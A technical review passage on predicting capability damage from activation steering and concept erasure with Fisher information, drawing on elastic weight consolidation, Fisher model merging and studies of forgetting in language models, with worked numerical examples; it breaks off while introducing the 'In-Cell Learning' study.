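# Predicting capability damage from activation edits using Fisher information

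## Activation edits, capability damage and Fisher information

An activation edit changes a language model's internal values while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers use these edits to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, or to remove information about a concept, such as a person's gender. The edits take little compute and are easy to undo, but they can unintentionally weaken other abilities, which is called capability damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods and found that such side effects generally increase with the intended effect.

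Fisher information, a matrix from statistics, measures how strongly a small change to a model affects its predictions. Researchers who retrain or merge models already use it to estimate how much a change to the weights will harm performance. The same mathematics applies to activations, so it might be used to estimate the capability damage from an activation edit before anyone makes it.

### Editing the residual stream

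A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer in a stack then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing itself, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, and an edit made at a middle layer can reach every later layer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

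A steering edit adds a fixed direction to the stream at one chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream vector, v is the steering vector and α is the edit strength. The steering vector is usually the difference between the model's mean activations at the chosen layer on two sets of prompts, one showing the behaviour and the other showing its opposite. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the standard form of this method.

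Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a widely used version, makes the two sets as alike as possible. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of prompts containing the same two-option question. One prompt ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the opposite letter. They averaged the difference in activations at that letter, then added the result at every token position after the user's prompt. They capped α because larger values made the model's writing visibly worse.

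Values of α are not directly comparable across papers because papers scale the steering vector v differently. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means by α, whereas Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, first scale v to length one and then multiply it by a typical magnitude for the layer. The same vector can also have different effects, because the change in the output depends on the hidden state that receives the vector and on the computation that follows (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026).

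Concept erasure works differently, because the edit itself varies with the input. The aim is a transformation of the activations after which a chosen class of classifiers can no longer read off a concept. *LEACE* (2023) takes the class to be all linear classifiers, and proves that they do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Its edit has the form

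δ(h) = −A(h − μ)

where μ is the mean activation over the data and A is a fixed matrix computed from the data's covariances. An activation sitting at the mean does not move at all. One that lies twice as far out in the same direction moves twice as far. For a concept with two values, such as male and female, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the method removes at most one direction, after a rescaling that evens out the variance. So a steering vector comes with one δ for every prompt, while an eraser comes with a whole distribution of them.

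### Three meanings of damage

People who write that an edit "hurt the model" may have any of three quantities in mind, and these can disagree completely.

One is movement of the output distribution. The common measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities p before the edit with the probabilities q after it:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum is over possible next tokens y, and the result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It can be computed without knowing the right answer. Some of the change an edit makes to the distribution is intended, so steering researchers often report off-target KL. For example, *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the tokens that express the target concept, such as "run" and "runs" for verb endings, rescales the remaining probabilities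 to sum to one, and computes KL divergence on those.

Another measure is the change in loss on a task. For a question with a known answer, the loss is minus the log of the probability the model assigns to that answer. Unlike KL divergence, this change can be negative, because an edit can lower the loss.

The last is the change in benchmark accuracy. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a multiple-choice benchmark computes accuracy. The scorer takes the model's probability for each option, discards the rest of the vocabulary, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and picks the option with the largest. The model gets a point if that option is correct and none otherwise.

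Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, of which B is correct. In this invented example, the unedited model gives A 39%, B 41%, and C and D 10% each, so it answers correctly. Here are four possible edits to the model.

| Edit | A | B (correct) | C | D | KL (nats) | Change in loss | Scores the point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A and B | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.001 | +0.05 | No |
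| Flatten the options | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | +0.38 | Yes |
| Swap A and C | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0 | Yes |
| Sharpen towards B | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.54 | −0.86 | Yes |

The only edit that loses the point has the smallest KL divergence. The edit with the largest KL divergence, about 1,500 times greater, improves the loss and leaves the score unchanged. On a real model the gap can be even wider, because KL divergence over the full vocabulary also counts probability that moves among tokens outside the four options, which doesn't affect the score.

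Two edits with the same KL divergence can have very different effects on accuracy. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. At the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on a set of school mathematics problems, one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, stored models' weights at lower precision and found that accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Both studies changed weights, but the mismatch between the measures comes from how people score outputs, so there is no reason to expect activation edits to be different.

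Published measurements do not always fit neatly under one of these headings. Panickssery and colleagues tested for side effects on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects, but reported the average probability of the correct answer, which is closer to a loss than to an accuracy. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats capability loss and off-target distortion as separate concerns.

### What Fisher information measures

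Write p(y|h) for the probability of next token y when the activation is h. Let g_y be the gradient of log p(y|h) with respect to h, a vector showing how the log-probability of y responds to a nudge in each coordinate. The Fisher information at h is the average of the outer product of this gradient with itself:

F(h) = Σ p(y|h) g_y g_yᵀ

For a set of prompts, we also average F(h) over the prompts. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) separates the two averages in the definition. The inputs come from the data, but the labels y come from the model's predicted distribution. Using the dataset's correct answers as labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, and the derivation below does not hold for it.

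The link to KL divergence comes from a Taylor expansion. Suppose an edit moves h to h + δ. For each token,

log p(y|h+δ) − log p(y|h) ≈ g_yᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_yδ

where H_y is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(y|h). KL divergence is minus the average of the left-hand side, with tokens weighted by p(y|h).

The first-order part of that average is Σ p(y|h) g_yᵀδ. Since p(y|h) g_y is the gradient of p(y|h), summing it over y gives the gradient of the total probability. The total is 1 for every h, so its gradient is zero and the first-order term vanishes. This also follows from KL divergence being zero at δ = 0 and never negative, which makes δ = 0 a minimum, where the gradient is zero.

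The second-order part survives. Differentiating log p twice gives H_y = (∇²p)/p − g_y g_yᵀ. Averaged over tokens, the piece with ∇²p disappears for the same reason as before, and what remains is −F. The two minus signs cancel:

KL(p_h ‖ p_{h+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

*Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives the error as third order in the size of δ. KL divergence is not symmetric in general, but *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) notes that swapping the two distributions does not change the second-order approximation.

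The same expansion holds when δ is a change to the weights or the input rather than to an activation. Continual learning uses the weight version to penalise weight changes, and *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives the input version. For a hidden layer, the gradients just have to pass back through all the layers above it.

At the logits, Felicio writes the divergence as half the variance of the logit shifts, with each shift weighted by its token's current predicted probability. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance, as it should, because the probabilities don't change.

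### A two-token example

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and its activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂. The logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is 2h₁ + h₂, and on the current prompt "yes" has probability 0.8.

The gradient of log-probability is then (0.4, 0.2) for "yes" and (−1.6, −0.8) for "no". Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these cancel, as they must. Their weighted outer products add up to

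F = [ 0.64  0.32 ; 0.32  0.16 ]

For the edit δ = (0.5, 0), the estimate is ½ × 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.080 nats. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) writes KL divergence in terms of the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum. With that expression, the exact value is ln(1 + 4e) − ln 5 − 0.8, or 0.065 nats. Other edits along the same axis compare as follows.

| Edit δ | Probability of "yes" after | ½ δᵀFδ | Exact KL | Error of the estimate |
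|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0) | 0.816 | 0.00080 | 0.00078 | 2% too high |
| (−0.05, 0) | 0.784 | 0.00080 | 0.00082 | 2% too low |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.916 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 23% too high |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.595 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 16% too low |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.988 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 85% too high |
| (−1.5, 0) | 0.166 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 26% too low |

The estimate is very accurate for small edits but less so for large ones. Its errors on large edits have opposite signs depending on whether the edit pushes towards the likelier token or away from it, because the quadratic form has the same value for δ and −δ.

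An edit's direction matters as well as its length. The edit (1, −2) is more than four times as long as (0.5, 0), but it leaves 2h₁ + h₂ unchanged, so both the estimate and the exact KL divergence are zero. Fisher information accounts for direction, which is its main advantage over measuring only an edit's length.

The estimate does not capture whether an edit raises or lowers the loss for a given label. In the example, if "yes" is the correct answer, the edit (0.05, 0) lowers the loss by 0.019 and (−0.05, 0) raises it by 0.021, yet both have the same estimate of 0.0008. Once the label is fixed, the first-order term no longer cancels, and for a small edit it is much larger than the second-order term.

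The first-order term also cancels if the right answer to questions like this one is "yes" eight times in ten, as the model predicts. The average rise in loss then equals the KL divergence exactly. Using ½ δᵀFδ to predict lost performance therefore assumes that the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. That may be roughly true for some abilities and badly wrong for others.

To affect accuracy, an edit must also be large enough to change the model's answer. Here the answer switches to "no" only when the edit lowers h₁ by more than about 0.69, the point at which the two logits are equal. With more than two possible tokens, two prompts can have the same F but need edits of very different sizes to change the answer.

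### The forecasting question

To forecast damage to a particular ability a, such as arithmetic or translation, one would average F over prompts that exercise it. This gives a separate matrix for each ability, called the ability-specific Fisher, F_a. The quadratic forecast for an edit δ is then ½ δᵀF_aδ, which becomes ½ α² vᵀF_a v for a steering vector v scaled by α. One can compute this forecast from the unedited model and the planned edit, without running the edited model on any benchmark.

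Ong and colleagues ask a closely related question, whether side effects on behaviours such as concision can be predicted before steering, but they use a different method that does not involve Fisher information. Others have separately tested some of the steps from F to KL divergence, to loss, to accuracy. As of December 2026, no known study covers all of these steps for individual abilities and checks the result against drops in benchmark scores. It is therefore still unknown whether F, computed before the edit, is enough to predict which abilities will fall and by how much.

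## Forecasting damage in continual learning and model merging

When a neural network learns a new task, it often gets much worse at the tasks it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the study of how to prevent it. Model merging has a similar problem. It combines fine-tuned copies of a model by averaging their weights, and the merged model can do worse on a task than the copy fine-tuned for it.

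Continual learning and model merging together have ten years of experiments with Fisher information. The results are relevant to activation edits because adding a fixed steering vector has the same effect as changing a layer's bias.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It works as follows:

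1. Train the network on task A and save its weights, θ_A.
2. Compute the diagonal of the Fisher matrix at θ_A, averaging over task A's data. This gives one sensitivity, F_i, for each weight.
3. Train on task B, with a penalty for moving away from θ_A:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffness proportional to F_i. The number λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. If λ = 1 and δ = θ − θ_A, the penalty is ½ δᵀFδ, with the off-diagonal entries of F set to zero.

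Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. For weights θ and data from both tasks,

log p(θ|A,B) = log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. Task A enters only through p(θ|A), which is too complicated to compute. Elastic weight consolidation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on θ_A, using F_i as the precision (one over the variance) of weight i. This is called the Laplace approximation. The penalty is quadratic because it comes from the logarithm of this Gaussian.

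A Taylor expansion leads to the same place and shows that the penalty is also a forecast. Near θ_A, the loss on the old task is

L_A(θ_A + δ) ≈ L_A(θ_A) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of L_A and H is its matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum g is zero. If the labels also occur as often as the model predicts, H equals F. The old task's loss should then rise by ½ δᵀFδ, so EWC charges the network for the damage it is about to do.

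The forecast needs all of the following to hold:

- Training on task A has reached a minimum.
- The weights move only a little, so higher-order terms are negligible.
- The inputs stay the same, because F averages over task A's data and other inputs would give another F.
- The labels match the model's probabilities.
- The weights do not interact, since EWC keeps only the diagonal of F.

The first of these is hard to satisfy for a language model's individual abilities. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all kinds of text. At a minimum of that average, the gradients for arithmetic, translation and everything else sum to zero, but the gradient for arithmetic alone need not be zero. A small change δ can then raise the loss on arithmetic and lower it on translation through a first-order term, which ½ δᵀF_aδ omits.

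### How good the EWC forecast is

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but also kept the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, the network learned new tasks well and retained the earlier ones. The researchers then trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play on each game as one point. Without EWC, its total score stayed below one. With EWC, it learned several games, though it did worse than ten separate networks would have.

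That shortfall led them to test the Fisher estimate directly. They trained a network on a single game, added random noise to its weights and measured its score. Noise that fell mainly on weights with low F_i did less harm than noise spread evenly over all weights, so F had identified important weights. They also confined the noise to directions in which, according to F, the output should not change at all. This noise still lowered the score as much as the noise on low-F_i weights did. They concluded that their method was over-confident about which weights were unimportant.

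In this test, then, F was useful for ranking changes but gave the wrong amount of damage. EWC can still work because its users tune λ, which compensates for any error in the overall scale of F. The Atari experiments used λ = 400. Van de Ven computed F in five ways on a digit-recognition benchmark, and each version of EWC reached about 99% accuracy, against 85% without EWC, but one version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than another. Someone forecasting damage in nats or benchmark points has no such λ to tune unless they first make some edits and measure the damage.

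Kirkpatrick and colleagues' comparison of Fisher matrices between pairs of tasks is more encouraging for ability-specific forecasts. When two tasks differed only in a small central square of pixels, their matrices overlapped strongly in every layer. When nearly all the pixels differed, the overlap was small in the early layers and large near the output, where both tasks use the same digit labels. So, at least in a small network, differences in F can match differences between the tasks. Abilities that share most of their computation would have similar matrices and similar forecasts.

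### Merging models by minimising damage

Suppose two copies of a model have weights θ₁ and θ₂ after fine-tuning on different tasks. Moving the first copy to some merged weights θ should cost it about ½ (θ − θ₁)ᵀF₁(θ − θ₁), and likewise for the second. A natural choice is the θ with the smallest total damage:

minimise ½ (θ − θ₁)ᵀF₁(θ − θ₁) + ½ (θ − θ₂)ᵀF₂(θ − θ₂)

Setting the gradient to zero gives F₁(θ − θ₁) + F₂(θ − θ₂) = 0, and therefore

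θ = (F₁ + F₂)⁻¹ (F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂)

Matena and Raffel (2021) introduced this method, Fisher merging, in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*. They give each model a Gaussian over its weights, as in EWC, and look for the weights that are most probable under all the Gaussians together. They keep only the diagonal of each F, so each merged weight is an average in which models more sensitive to that weight count for more. If every F_i is the same, Fisher merging reduces to plain averaging.

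If a weight is 0 in model 1 with F = 4, and 1 in model 2 with F = 1, the merged weight is (4 × 0 + 1 × 1)/5 = 0.2. Here are the predicted damages for that value and some alternatives.

| Merged weight | Damage to model 1 | Damage to model 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep model 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 (Fisher merging) | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
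| 1 (keep model 2) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Plain averaging is worse here than keeping model 1 unchanged. Fisher merging achieves the lowest total damage by damaging model 2 four times as much as model 1, so a low total doesn't guarantee that each task is safe.

The same algebra gives a forecast of how well two models will merge. For one weight, the lowest possible total damage is

½ × F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂) × (θ₁ − θ₂)²

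which is 0.40 in the example. With diagonal matrices, one can add this up over all the weights before merging anything. It is large only where the two models disagree about a weight that matters to both.

Matena and Raffel tested whether the merged models performed better, which is less direct evidence than comparing predicted damage with measured damage. When they merged five fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three datasets. In a later experiment on scientific text, it did better on two datasets and worse on one, but all three differences were within one standard deviation across trials. They merged only models with the same starting point, because F describes the neighbourhood of one set of weights and may be uninformative far from it.

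### Gradient mismatch

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, explain merging errors differently. They compare the merged model with a target, the model one would get by training on both datasets at once. Suppose that each model minimises its loss ℓ plus a penalty ½‖θ‖². At the minimum the gradient is zero, so θ₁ = −∇ℓ₁(θ₁), and similarly for θ₂. The target θ₁₊₂, trained with weights α₁ and α₂ on the two losses, satisfies

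θ₁₊₂ = −α₁∇ℓ₁(θ₁₊₂) − α₂∇ℓ₂(θ₁₊₂)

Subtracting the weighted average of the separate models gives

θ₁₊₂ − (α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂) = −α₁[∇ℓ₁(θ₁₊₂) − ∇ℓ₁(θ₁)] − α₂[∇ℓ₂(θ₁₊₂) − ∇ℓ₂(θ₂)]

The left side is the error of the merged weights. Each bracket is a gradient mismatch, the difference between a loss's gradient at the target and its gradient at the model trained on that loss alone. The equation is exact, so, unlike the quadratic forecast, it does not require small changes.

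Its drawback is that it contains θ₁₊₂, the model that people use merging to avoid training. Daheim and colleagues therefore replace each mismatch with H(θ₁₊₂ − θ_t), where θ_t is the separately trained model, and in practice use the diagonal Fisher in place of H. The mismatch is then F times a displacement δ, which is the gradient of ½ δᵀFδ, so the two explanations agree when the losses are close to quadratic. They differ when a gradient changes unevenly between the two models, and gradient mismatch is then more reliable. Fisher merging is a special case of their method that ignores the pretrained model the copies have in common.

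They tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model, to tell positive reviews from negative ones on five datasets. Merges with a larger gradient mismatch had clearly higher test error. But they measured the mismatch using a model trained on all the data, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't test a forecast. Average accuracy was 94.1% for plain averaging, 94.3% for Fisher merging, 94.5% for their own method and 95.0% for the model trained on all the data. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) merged RoBERTa models with the same method and also found that it beat plain averaging only slightly. These are weak tests of Fisher information because plain averaging left little damage to prevent.

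A better test of forecasting would use many pairs of models, some of which merge badly. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (*Demystifying Mergeability*, 2026) fine-tuned an image model separately on 20 classification tasks, which gave 190 pairs of models, and merged each pair with five methods. Before merging, they computed 28 measures of how the two models were related, such as the distance between their weights and the similarity of their activations. They fitted a weighted sum of these measures to the merging results and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fit.

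The correlation between predicted and actual success ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and model size. Under all five methods, pairs merged better when the two models had similar loss gradients on a small sample of images. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, more than leaving out any other group of measures. This fits with gradient mismatch, although Zhou and colleagues compared the two models with each other rather than with a jointly trained target.

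None of the 28 measures uses Fisher information, so the study doesn't show whether F would have done better. It does show that the amount of damage is harder to predict than the ranking of pairs. Zhou and colleagues had fitted their weighted sum to maximise correlation. When they fitted it to the accuracies instead, the correlation on unseen tasks fell to about 0.15. They also measured success as an average over both tasks, so a pair that ruined one task could score the same as a pair that harmed both less severely.

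### Fisher information and forgetting in language models

*MIXSD* (2026) tested Fisher information more directly, on language models that lost abilities during fine-tuning. The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, invented arithmetic operations or real factual questions. Some models learned from fixed answers, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and others from answers they had helped to write. The study measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy over five benchmarks, three for mathematics, one for coding and one (MMLU) for general knowledge.

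The study estimated a diagonal empirical Fisher, F̂, for each original model from 979 examples drawn from the same five benchmarks. It then calculated how far each fine-tuned model's weight change, Δ, pointed in sensitive directions:

R = (ΔᵀF̂Δ / ‖Δ‖²) / (tr F̂ / d)

Here d is the number of weights, and tr F̂ / d is their average sensitivity. A change in a random direction has R close to 1. If R is above 1, the change falls more heavily on sensitive weights. The table gives the correlation of forgetting with R and with the size of the change, ‖Δ‖², over checkpoints saved during training.

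| Model | Checkpoints | Correlation with size | Correlation with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 42 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 4B | 45 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 8B | 40 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The direction of the weight change predicted forgetting much better than its size did, even with a crude version of F. This is the best evidence from weight changes that Fisher information is related to lost benchmark accuracy in language models.

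The quadratic forecast is proportional to ‖Δ‖² × R, whereas R alone divides out the size of the change. For a steering vector, R would be the same at every edit strength, so it couldn't be used to choose the strength. *MIXSD* gives no correlation for the quadratic forecast but lists both factors for each method. For the 4B model and the smaller set of invented facts, their products are:

| Training method | ‖Δ‖² | R | ‖Δ‖² × R | Average drop (points) |
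|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2 | 0.99 | 28 | 39.4 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 346.5 | 0.81 | 281 | 22.0 |
| Mixed self-distillation (rate 0.3) | 63.5 | 0.70 | 44 | 8.4 |
| Mixed self-distillation (rate 0.5) | 68.5 | 0.65 | 45 | 5.1 |

In on-policy self-distillation, the model generates answers and learns from a copy of itself that has the new fact in its context. Mixed self-distillation builds each training answer from the model's own tokens, some generated with the fact in context and some without. The rate is the share of tokens generated without it.

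The quadratic forecast ranks ordinary fine-tuning as the least harmful method, when it was actually the most harmful. The same is true for the 8B model on these facts. On the invented arithmetic, the 4B model's forecasts for ordinary fine-tuning and for mixed self-distillation at rate 0.3 are almost equal, at 19 and 18, but accuracy fell by 66.0 and 3.4 points. I would not attribute this to the quadratic form alone, since F̂ here is diagonal and empirical, and the outcome is accuracy rather than loss.

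After ordinary fine-tuning on the larger set of invented facts, 51% of the 1.7B model's wrong answers on MMLU mentioned invented names from the training data, and another 48% were short stock answers with no reasoning. This looks like a sudden change in how the model responds, which an estimate made at the original weights could easily miss.

The correlations also come from averages over five benchmarks, which hide large differences between abilities. These are the 4B model's scores before and after learning the smaller set of invented facts.

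| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 62.9 | 6.7 | 15.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.2 | 33.2 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.6 | 23.4 | 83.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.0 | 84.8 | 76.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.6 | 68.1 | 53.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 69 points on school mathematics and by one point on coding. On-policy self-distillation did less harm to mathematics but more to coding and general knowledge. A single R for each checkpoint can't predict both patterns. It could correlate well with the average drop but fail to predict the drop in coding. Testing that would require a separate F_a for each benchmark.

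The checkpoints are also not fully separate evidence, because many come from the same training run and those that share a training method tend to resemble each other. For the 4B model, ordinary fine-tuning had both the highest R and the largest drop on all three kinds of material. Some of the 0.82 may therefore reflect differences between methods, and R might do worse at ranking changes made by a single method.

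### Forecasts that do not use Fisher information

One alternative is to measure KL divergence instead of approximating it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. Measuring it directly avoids the errors of a second-order approximation but requires the fine-tuned model. The equivalent for steering would be to run the edited model on some prompts, which takes less compute than running full benchmarks but no longer forecasts damage from the unedited model alone.

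In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prevented forgetting by penalising the measured KL divergence between the model's predictions before and during fine-tuning, on older text or on text the model had generated itself. EWC's penalty approximates this one. When they fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the penalty almost eliminated its losses on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. It worked less well on very small models that had trained on so much text that they had little capacity left and had to give up some old performance to learn anything new. The results suggest that keeping KL divergence low on the right text protects abilities, but they don't establish how much accuracy a model loses at a given KL divergence, which a forecast needs.

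Other methods predict which individual examples a model will forget. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) describes two by Jin and Ren, one based on changes in logits and the other on associations between new tasks and old examples. Both rank old examples by their risk of being forgotten, which gives more detail than an average over benchmarks but doesn't show how likely the model is to forget any particular example.

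To estimate that probability, Su and Zhang taught language models new facts while tracking 64 old ones. They recorded each old fact's margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer, and counted a fact as forgotten when its margin fell below zero. They changed the weights slightly in a few directions, measured how each margin changed, and used those measurements to predict the effects of other small weight changes. Unlike the quadratic forecast, this first-order model predicts whether a change helps or hurts, and it accounts for how close each margin is to zero.

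The first-order model that Su and Zhang tested predicted the effects of small weight changes very well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But all five predictions about forgetting that they registered in advance failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one on which they had checked the first-order model.

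Reliable upper limits on the chance of forgetting were still possible for facts whose margin was large compared with how much the measured responses shifted during training. Limits that allowed for this shift held in all 112 test conditions, while limits that ignored it covered more facts but failed in 14 conditions.

Su and Zhang also proved that more careful local measurement cannot reliably predict forgetting outside the neighbourhood measured, because two systems can agree exactly within it, including in all derivatives up to any chosen order, and still differ in how likely they are to forget something once they leave it. Fisher information has the same limit because it is also a local measurement. A steering vector avoids one difficulty, since there is no training run during which the responses can shift, but it can still push activations well outside the region where the estimate is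 accurate.

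## How approximations to the Fisher matrix go wrong

The Fisher matrix of a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Researchers estimate it from a sample of text and usually keep only part of it. These shortcuts can make the quadratic forecast inaccurate even when the edit is small enough for the second-order approximation to hold.

How much an approximation's error matters depends on what the forecast is used for. If the approximation multiplies every forecast by the same factor, the predicted damage in nats is wrong, but the edits are still ranked correctly. If the factor varies between edits, the ranking can also be wrong. If it varies between abilities, the wrong ability can appear to be at risk.

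### Which labels to use

Computing Fisher information exactly takes a gradient for every possible label, weighted by the probability the model gives that label. This is practical with ten classes but very slow with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A faster method takes one gradient per input, for a label sampled from the model's predictions, and gives the right answer on average. Using the dataset's correct label takes the same amount of compute but gives the empirical Fisher instead.

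Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information. They also argue that the usual justification for it, that a well-trained model's predictions are close to the true distribution of labels, relies on conditions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

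The earlier two-token model shows how large the error can be. If "yes" has probability p, the true Fisher information for the coordinate h₁ is 4p(1 − p). The empirical Fisher is 4(1 − p)² when the correct answer is "yes" and 4p² when it is "no".

| Probability of "yes" | True Fisher | Empirical, "yes" correct | Empirical, "no" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
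| 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 3.92 |
| 0.999 | 0.0040 | 0.000004 | 3.99 |

At 99% confidence, the empirical Fisher is 99 times too small when the model is right and 99 times too large when it is wrong. These errors cancel only if the model is right as often as its confidence implies. Suppose it is 99% confident on every question about two subjects, but is right 99% of the time on one and 80% on the other. The true Fisher information is 0.04 for both subjects, but the empirical Fisher is 0.04 for the first and 0.78 for the second, which makes the second look 20 times more fragile. Using dataset labels can therefore distort the ranking of abilities by fragility as well as the size of each forecast.

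Sampled labels avoid this bias but can be very noisy. When the model is 99% confident in a label, the estimate from one sample is usually 0.0004, but 1% of the time it is 3.92. An estimate from 100 such prompts has a 37% chance of missing the rare label, in which case it is 99 times too low.

Van de Ven also tested these methods with EWC on Split CIFAR-10, a series of five image-classification tasks that is harder than the digit-recognition benchmark. Average accuracy was 84.9% with exact labels, 83.8% with sampled labels and 83.3% with dataset labels, compared with 69.5% without EWC. Using exact labels on 500 images gave 84.6% and took less time than sampling labels for all of them. The standard errors were about 0.7 points, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but the result supports his advice to save computation by using fewer examples rather than cruder labels.

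### When the model is confident

Even the true Fisher information falls almost to zero when a model is confident. The likely label has a tiny gradient because its probability can hardly rise further. The other labels have large gradients but almost no weight in the average.

This is correct for small edits, which barely change a confident prediction. But it means the forecast for an ability the model has mastered can be close to zero for almost any edit. In the example with p = 0.999, lowering h₁ by 3.45 makes the two answers equally likely. The forecast for that edit is 0.024 nats, but the actual KL divergence is 0.69 nats.

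A few uncertain tokens can dominate an ability-specific Fisher. In the two-token model, 99 tokens at p = 0.999 together contribute 0.40 to the total, and a single token at p = 0.5 contributes 1.00. In a worked arithmetic answer, the uncertain token might be a choice between "so" and "therefore" while the digits are nearly certain. The forecast would then mostly measure changes in wording.

### Averaging gradients before squaring them

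Each diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix is an average of squared gradients, with one gradient per token. It is easy to compute the square of the average gradient instead. For n tokens with gradients g₁ to gₙ, that square is

(1/n²) (Σ g_t² + Σ g_s g_t)

where the second sum runs over pairs of different tokens. If the gradients average zero and are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero on average. The first sum averages n times the mean of g², so the result is the mean of g² divided by n.

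Suppose, for example, that there are two tokens and each token's gradient is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each squared gradient is always 1. The average of the two gradients is 1, 0, 0 or −1 in the four equally likely cases, so the mean of its square is ½.

Van de Ven suggests that this error is common because PyTorch returns one combined gradient for a batch of examples. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square this combined gradient. This version of EWC needed a much larger λ for digit recognition, as one would expect if it underestimates the overall scale of F.

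The error can also distort a ranking of abilities if n differs between them. Averaging over a 200-token solution to a mathematics problem could lower the estimate by a factor of 200, while a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question would not lower it at all. Mathematics would then look far too robust compared with multiple-choice answering.

### The failed forecast in *In-Cell Learning*

Liu, Lu and colleagues appear to have met this problem in *In-Cell Learning* (2026). They add new facts to a language model without changing its compressed file. The file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each code covers an interval of values, called a cell. A weight can move within its cell without changing its code. They hoped to use Fisher information to predict how much harm these movements could do.

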